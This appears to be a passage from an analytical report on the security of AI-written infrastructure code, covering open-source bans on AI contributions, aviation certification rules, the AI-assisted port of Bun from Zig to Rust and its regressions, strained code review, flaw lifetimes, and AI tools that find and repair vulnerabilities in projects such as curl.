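These bans are weak evidence that AI-written code is insecure, because security was not the main reason for them. QEMU's maintainers were concerned that contributors cannot honestly certify the origin of code from a model whose training data has unclear copyright. NetBSD calls AI-written code "tainted", its term for code whose licence may not allow the project to use it. Gentoo did cite poor quality, along with copyright and ethical objections.

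Bans probably reduce the amount of AI-written code, since many contributors will respect them. But a contributor who ignores a ban has reason to hide it, and the style detectors researchers have used are far too unreliable to prove a violation. A project with a ban will therefore have an unknown amount of AI-written code, none of it declared. LLVM's rule is easier to check, because a reviewer can ask why a line is there and see whether the contributor knows.

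Refusing AI-written code doesn't protect maintainers from false AI-generated bug reports, which take time away from reviewing code. The curl project, whose software transfers data for a vast number of programs and devices, accepts code written with AI help if it meets the usual standards. But curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, in January 2026 because it received so many worthless AI-generated reports, as Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. In a later version of their documentation, the Linux kernel developers complain about the same problem and tell people who find bugs with AI to demonstrate the bug and test a fix before reporting it.

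### What aviation software has to prove

In some fields, a regulator has to approve the software before anyone can use it. For aircraft, the usual standard is DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At level A, where a failure could bring down the plane, the developer has to show, among other things, that:

- every requirement leads to specific code and tests, and all the code can be traced back to a requirement;
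- the software passes tests based on the requirements, including tests with abnormal input;
- the tests exercise the code thoroughly enough;
- someone other than the author has done much of the checking.

None of this depends on who or what wrote the code. "Thoroughly enough" has a precise meaning at level A. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The flawed access check in the OpenClaw illustration rejected a sender only if the list of permitted users was not empty and the sender was not on it. Three tests would be necessary for it:

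| List | Sender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has names | Not on it | Rejected |
| Has names | On it | Let in |
| Empty | Not on it | Let in |

An ordinary test with one permitted user and one who is not permitted covers only the first two rows. Testing the third row, which the standard would require, exposes the flaw, provided the requirements define what should happen when the list is empty.

This kind of measurement is less useful for finding a missing check, because it applies only to conditions that are in the code. If a function lacks a length check, testers would have to find the flaw through the required tests of abnormal input, which reveal it only if someone thinks to try an input that is too long.

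DO-178C also limits which steps an AI tool can replace. A tool needs its own approval, called qualification, if it takes over a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. A developer can therefore use an unqualified language model to write code, as long as people check the code in full. Using the model in place of a required review would be much harder to justify, because the developer would have to show that it performs the review dependably.

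The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart, EASA, published guidance on AI in 2024, but it mainly concerns trained models that run in aviation systems, for example to recognise a runway. Code written with a model's help during development would fall under the ordinary software rules. Those rules look fairly robust to model errors, because they don't depend on the author being reliable. They are also very expensive to follow, and projects such as the Linux kernel and OpenSSL don't develop their code this way.

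### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory errors kept recurring. Rust prevents many of these errors because its compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, except in sections the programmer marks "unsafe". So in May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

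*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the rewrite took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He is not a neutral source, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public. But he describes the process and its mistakes in unusual detail.

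Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others, which saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, had to look for reasons the changes were wrong. Another copy then applied the corrections. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed on six platforms. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner supervised the agents, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code next to the original.

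He can't have read all of it closely, because the final change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 for each of the 11 days. He mostly reviewed the process and relied on the tests and the AI reviewers to check individual lines. The AI reviewers found serious errors, including one that would have released the same memory twice, but it is harder to know how many they missed.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Simplified, one of them was:

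```
assert(insert(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

The Zig and Rust lines each add a file to a list and check that it is in the expected position. The Zig line always runs, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the part that adds the file, from the version that users receive. As a result, the feature worked in developers' tests but failed for some users.

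In another case, an agent had filled in a temporary number with a comment that a later phase would replace it, but nobody replaced it. This reduced the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit and triggered a second mistake, which people had made in the original Zig code and the agents had copied. The program tried to use a position just past the end of a list. The Zig version had no check against this on macOS and Linux, so it could have overwritten other memory. The Rust version stopped with an error instead, which is less dangerous.

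A third regression crashed Bun when it read a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes. This could be a minor nuisance if the file came from a trusted source, but if a server read files from strangers this way, it was a vulnerability, because any stranger could have crashed the server.

The nineteen regressions are only those that someone had noticed when Sumner published the number, less than two months after merging the code. At that time, the new version was available only as a preview and inside Claude Code. These limits may partly explain why the rate seems very low, at about one regression for every 28,000 lines of the original.

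### Defects reported since the port

Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) relayed a report that supposedly safe parts of the new code could refer to memory that the program had already released. The proposed fix was to mark the function responsible as unsafe. Reviewers looking for memory errors in Rust concentrate on the unsafe sections, which in July made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, so they can miss a function that should have been marked unsafe but wasn't.

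An unofficial digest of Bun's commits, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), counts 36 security issues that the project patched in the week of the merge. It doesn't separate new flaws from those the agents had copied from the Zig version. Sumner also reports 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge, but doesn't say how many flaws they found.

Bun 1.4.0 was the first numbered release in Rust. The notes for its successor, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), list 202 fixes, one of which corrected an insecure default. If a program's encrypted request included a "Host" header, Bun checked the server's certificate against the name in that header instead of the address the program had requested. Many proxies, which are programs that forward requests, copy this header from the user's request, so a user could choose which name the certificate had to match. The notes don't give the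 port to Rust as the cause. Node.js, the older program that Bun imitates, does the same in one of its components, so human programmers may have put this behaviour into Bun long before the port.

The number of fixes is also not a sign of trouble, since there were more than 2,900 between versions 1.3.0 and 1.4, by Bun's count. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released a day after 1.4.1, fixed two new regressions, but at least one of them came from 1.4.1, not from the port.

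Some independent evidence also suggests that the port worked. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code was already running on the Rust version in July. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tested the new version with a script that had used more than 900 megabytes of memory on the old one, and memory use peaked at about 118 megabytes. A database fault that used to cause lockups after a restart no longer occurred in Prisma's tests.

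The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can write infrastructure software on a large scale without a person reading every line, and that the result can be good enough for wide use. It is weaker evidence about new code, because the agents had a working original to compare each file with and an enormous set of tests that didn't depend on the programming language, while someone adding a new feature to a kernel has neither.

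### Whether reviewers keep up

The best data on review comes from a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

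Because more people were also contributing, the company's total number of pull requests grew faster than the average per developer:

| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

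The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11), because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total more than tripled. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), so people did more review overall, but review grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones as the others, but took around 20% longer. The decline in attention affected all changes, including code that people had written themselves.

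So far, this has had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier work stayed flat. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects and incidents. By the formula for surviving flaws, 3.1 times as many changes would let through 3.1 times as many flaws if the other two factors stayed the same.

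Infrastructure projects may face less of this pressure, because most are old. At this company, developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Results from other organisations are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI went unreviewed more often than those without, typically by 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit many pull requests. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, the same share as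 before AI agents arrived, though they wrote fewer comments per line.

Xu and colleagues studied the use of a much older tool, Copilot, in open-source software. Its June 2021 preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the researchers compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with ones in other languages, before and after the release. In the supported languages, the least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The most experienced developers made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more code, and contributions needed 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them.

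The comparison doesn't show who used Copilot, and anything else that changed in those languages in mid-2021 would distort it. The extra rework may mean that the contributions were worse, but it happened before merging, so reviewers were catching at least some of the problems. The loss of the experts' own output may matter more, because they are the most likely to notice an omission like the one behind Heartbleed.

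ITPro's *AI-generated code is fast becoming the biggest enterprise security risk* reports two surveys. Nearly half of developers fail to check AI-written code, according to Sonar's survey, and AI-written code causes one in five breaches, according to Aikido's. Both companies sell tools that check code, so they profit from these results. Sonar's figure is self-reported, and ITPro doesn't explain whether it means developers who never check or those who sometimes skip it. Aikido's figure deserves much more doubt, because establishing what caused a breach takes an investigation and a survey can only collect opinions. Sonar's result is at least consistent with what researchers have seen when they watched developers work.

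### How long flaws stay hidden

Vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average, from the commit that introduces them to the one that fixes them, according to *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). The average was about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, where the Heartbleed bug was found sooner than that. An earlier analysis by Kees Cook, who works on Linux kernel security, put the kernel's average at around five years.

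Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw is about as likely to come to light in its fifth year as in its first. The share of flaws that people have fixed after *t* years is then:

share fixed = 1 − e^(−t ÷ average lifetime)

Applied to recent code, this gives the share of vulnerabilities that projects should have fixed by October 2026:

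| Code merged in | Average lifetime 2 years (Chromium) | 4 years (all projects) | 7 years (OpenSSL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 58% | 35% | 22% |
| July 2025 | 46% | 27% | 16% |
| January 2026 | 31% | 17% | 10% |

A project like OpenSSL would by now have found only about a tenth of the vulnerabilities in code it merged in January 2026. Even if that code had five, there would be a 59% chance (0.90⁵) that nobody had found any of them yet. Only one of the ten latest cases that Georgia Tech linked to AI was an infrastructure flaw, and there has been no known disaster. Because flaws can take so long to find, both facts are weak evidence that AI-written infrastructure code is safe.

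The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that have been found, so the true average, including flaws still hidden, is probably longer. But the data come from years when people did most of the searching. If AI tools now find flaws much faster, the shares in the table are too low, and a clean record would be stronger evidence that the code is sound.

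The delay in finding flaws applies equally to human-written code, so researchers can fairly compare AI and human changes from the same months before most of the flaws surface. In the kernel, the Assisted-by tag could separate the two groups. Patches whose authors concealed their use of AI would be counted as human-written, which would make any difference look smaller than it is.

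## AI tools that find and repair flaws

The models that write flawed code can also find and repair flaws, including ones that people left in infrastructure software years ago. This is the strongest reply to the worry about AI-written code, because users are at risk from every flaw in their software, whoever wrote it. The number of flaws changes like this:

flaws next year = flaws this year + flaws introduced − flaws removed

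Suppose an encryption library has 210 hidden flaws, and each lasts seven years on average, about as long as in OpenSSL. If a flaw is equally likely to come to light at any age, the developers remove about a seventh of them each year, or 30. If they also introduce 30, the number stays at 210. In general, the number settles where introductions and removals are equal:

long-run number of flaws = flaws introduced per year × average lifetime in years

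If AI doubled the number of new flaws to 60 a year but cut their average lifetime to two years, the library would end up with 120 flaws. If it cut the lifetime only to five years, the library would end up with 300. AI therefore makes the library safer in the long run only if it shortens the lifetime of flaws by a larger factor than it increases the number of new ones.

Nobody can count hidden flaws, old or new. Fixes are the easiest part to observe because projects publish them, so most of the evidence concerns the benefit of AI, the flaws it helps remove, rather than the flaws it introduces.

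### Searches of widely used software

The first large efforts date from 2025. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, had reported 20 by August of that year, mostly in open-source programs such as FFmpeg. The same month, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the code.

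AI tools found far more flaws in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The flaw counts come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and most of the partners' findings are still private.

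Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running counts. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
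| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these reports were probably wrong or duplicates, and Anthropic may not notice a fix that a project publishes without an advisory. But several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

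Outside security firms checked 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and judged 94.2% of them real. This rate includes flaws already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is an upper limit on the share of useful new findings.

The published records cover important infrastructure software, such as OpenSSL, the Linux kernel and the web server nginx. They include 13 CVEs in wolfSSL, one of them for a flaw that let attackers forge the certificates that identify websites. Georgia Tech's latest dashboard entries link only one wolfSSL flaw to a coding agent. The two counts don't fairly compare how many flaws AI removes with how many it introduces, because Georgia Tech misses AI code that the tool didn't sign, and Anthropic's list doesn't show who wrote the flawed code, so AI could have written some of it.

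### curl's verdict on the reports

The best independent evidence comes from curl, because its maintainers publish their own assessments of the reports they receive. Until 2024, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty were real vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5%, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. He blamed AI-generated reports and people who exaggerated minor problems to get a reward. According to the news site LWN, he tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, banning those who used it, and shaming them publicly. None of this stopped the false reports, and curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

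AI was already finding real flaws in December 2025, when all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had been found by AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. From March 2026, false reports were no longer the main problem. The share of reports that were confirmed returned to about 15–16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI help, according to a summary of Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. The end of the reward may have driven away careless reporters, while better models made the remaining reports more accurate. Both changes happened within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

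More accurate reports also meant more work for maintainers. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Its maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Since 26 October, they have required people to report minor flaws in public, partly because they hope outsiders will help.

Three larger searches produced many more claims than vulnerabilities:

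| Search | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 |
| An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 within about a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

The June figures are from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the November figures are from daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Of the other 40 reports in November, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no bug at all, and one had the problem backwards. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to something worth fixing, close to the rate the security firms found, but curl considered only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities. The gap is partly because curl has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Still, a large count of "valid" findings can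 include many bugs that would never have harmed anyone.

The same scanner also found the first flaw that the curl team had rated high in severity since October 2023. When a program uploaded data to a malicious server, curl could use memory it had already released, and in rare conditions the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours of receiving the report on 15 September and brought its next release forward by two weeks, as Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se.

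Mythos Preview had reported no memory errors in curl in the May search, although the search covered the code for HTTP/2, the protocol involved in the flaw. If the flaw was already there, the search missed it. A search can find little because the software has few flaws or because the search was not good enough to find them.

By the time of the November assessment, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with only 188 published in its whole history up to May. AI has almost certainly increased the number of flaws removed from curl. Because curl is so thoroughly tested, the same tools might find many more serious flaws in other software.

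### Security fixes with an AI signature

AI tools also help write the fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* covers 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. The study searched the projects' histories for traces of AI tools and matched them to the commits that the advisories cited. It found matches for 498 advisories but dropped 29 because "Devin" was a human contributor rather than the AI agent of that name. Of the remaining 469 advisories, 448 cited a commit that credited an AI tool, and 21 cited a commit that only added instructions or settings for one.

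The share of advisories with these traces rose quickly:

| Period | Share of advisories |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 1.0% |
| January to September 2026 | 4.1% |
| July to September 2026, by month | 6.4–9.9% |

About 53% of these advisories were for flaws of high or critical severity, compared with 50% of other advisories from the same months. Projects were therefore using AI to repair serious flaws as well as minor ones.

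These shares are far above the 0.17% of advisories that Georgia Tech linked to AI-written code, but the difference doesn't show that AI repairs many more flaws than it causes. A fix is always recent, while the flaw may date from before agents existed. The study also didn't test whether the fixes worked, and some of the cited commits may have only added a test or adapted an existing fix for an older version.

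### Repairs that fail or add new flaws

For the study that *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarises, researchers examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. They used static analysis and manual checks to confirm 56 vulnerabilities, then asked newer models to find and repair them:

| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities repaired |
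|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| GPT-5 | 44 of 56 | 44 of 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Each model left 12 to 14 vulnerabilities unrepaired, a clear improvement on the roughly 50% success rate in an October 2024 test. The newest models would probably do better still. But static analysis had found all of these flaws first, so the test shows little about flaws that only a model or an expert would notice. The models also raised false alarms, in one case reporting several kinds of vulnerability in a harmless line that wrote a message to a log. The summary gives no overall rate of false alarms, which maintainers would need to estimate how much of their time such a tool would take.

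In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 security-related tasks, ten times for each of two repair methods. A second model reviewed each program, and the first model then revised it. The revisions reduced the average number of static analysis warnings per program from 1.34 to 0.78. When the model also received the original warnings, the average fell to about 0.58. However, 15–22% of the revisions introduced at least one new type of warning.

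The larger reduction is partly due to how Surikov measured success, because he gave the model warnings from the same tools he later used to score its work. He also checked only that the revised programs had valid syntax, not that they still worked, so a model could remove a warning by deleting the feature that caused it.

Maintainers have seen similar problems with real fixes. One of the 45 reports to curl in November proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Some of the other proposed patches were almost exactly right, but curl's developers more often had to work out the fix themselves. Stenberg notes that whenever curl publishes its fixes, researchers use AI to look for related mistakes that the fixes missed. This work is useful, but it means a project may have to repair the same part of its code several times.

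### From a fix to the machines that need it

A correct fix helps users only once they install it. In February 2026, Anthropic publicised three flaws that AI had found in OpenSC, Ghostscript and the image library CGIF. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) could find no CVE for any of them and noted that two of the fixes did not appear to be in a release. Users with the latest release of those two programs could therefore still have been vulnerable.

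Anthropic's own count is similarly ambiguous. Its dashboard describes a patched flaw as one with a released fix, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that "a patch has landed", which can happen before a release. Under either definition, the count doesn't measure how many users have installed the fix.

Warnings have also slowed down. *Agents on the Patch Path* reports that by late September, GitHub had reviewed 10,492 advisories from 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. When a project published its own advisory, GitHub typically took 0.4 days to review it in January but 41.4 days in September. GitHub's automatic alerts depend on this review, so developers relying on them could have waited about six weeks to learn that a dependency was unsafe. Advisories with AI-assisted fixes waited about as long for review as others.

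Attackers can read a fix as soon as it is public and work out which flaw it repairs. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours. If attackers get faster but users don't install updates any sooner, publishing more fixes could temporarily increase the danger, even though it eventually makes the software safer. Curl's maintainers accept a smaller risk of this kind when they discuss minor flaws in public before releasing a fix.

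Some infrastructure software is especially exposed. An industrial controller may run for years between updates because stopping it is expensive, so a fix might not reach it until long after attackers have learned about the flaw.

### Why finding flaws is easier than avoiding them

A model that can find a flaw may still write the same flaw itself. Finding a flaw often takes many searches, but only one has to succeed. If each search has a 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw, 20 independent searches have a 99% chance (1 − 0.80²⁰) of spotting it at least once. The chance would be lower if the searches tend to miss the same flaws. Testing the running program can then weed out false alarms.

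An agent that writes code has to get every security check right. If it omits a necessary check 5% of the time, a program that needs 20 checks has a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

An agent's instructions also matter, because someone who asks for a new feature may never mention security. This helps to explain why the agents Sun and colleagues tested could identify 69.9% of the vulnerabilities in their own code when the researchers asked them to look for flaws. Surikov's results suggest that writing and repairing code are partly separate skills. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest warnings after revision, by a small margin.

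A project can use AI tools to find flaws before it merges a change. Curl has AI tools review proposed changes alongside its human reviewers, and Stenberg says that the code would be worse without the tools. A flaw that a reviewer catches at this stage doesn't add to the count of flaws introduced, and users never have to install a fix for it. However, the tools give maintainers more comments to read, some of them wrong.

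### Measuring the net effect

No published study measures whether AI has increased or reduced the total number of flaws in infrastructure software. The closest attempt is the score by Wang and colleagues, which subtracts AI's share of fixes from its share of introduced flaws, but it depends on a detector that is wrong too often. Anthropic counts flaws found and patched but not flaws introduced, Georgia Tech counts some of the flaws introduced, and *Agents on the Patch Path* counts fixes without checking who wrote the original error.

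Researchers could make a better estimate from curl's advisories. Each one lists the versions that contain the flaw, so they could work out when developers introduced each of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. If most are old, AI is mainly clearing a backlog left by people, but if many are recent, new flaws are replacing some of those the project removes. The researchers would still have to allow for recent flaws that nobody has found yet, and know which changes AI helped to write.
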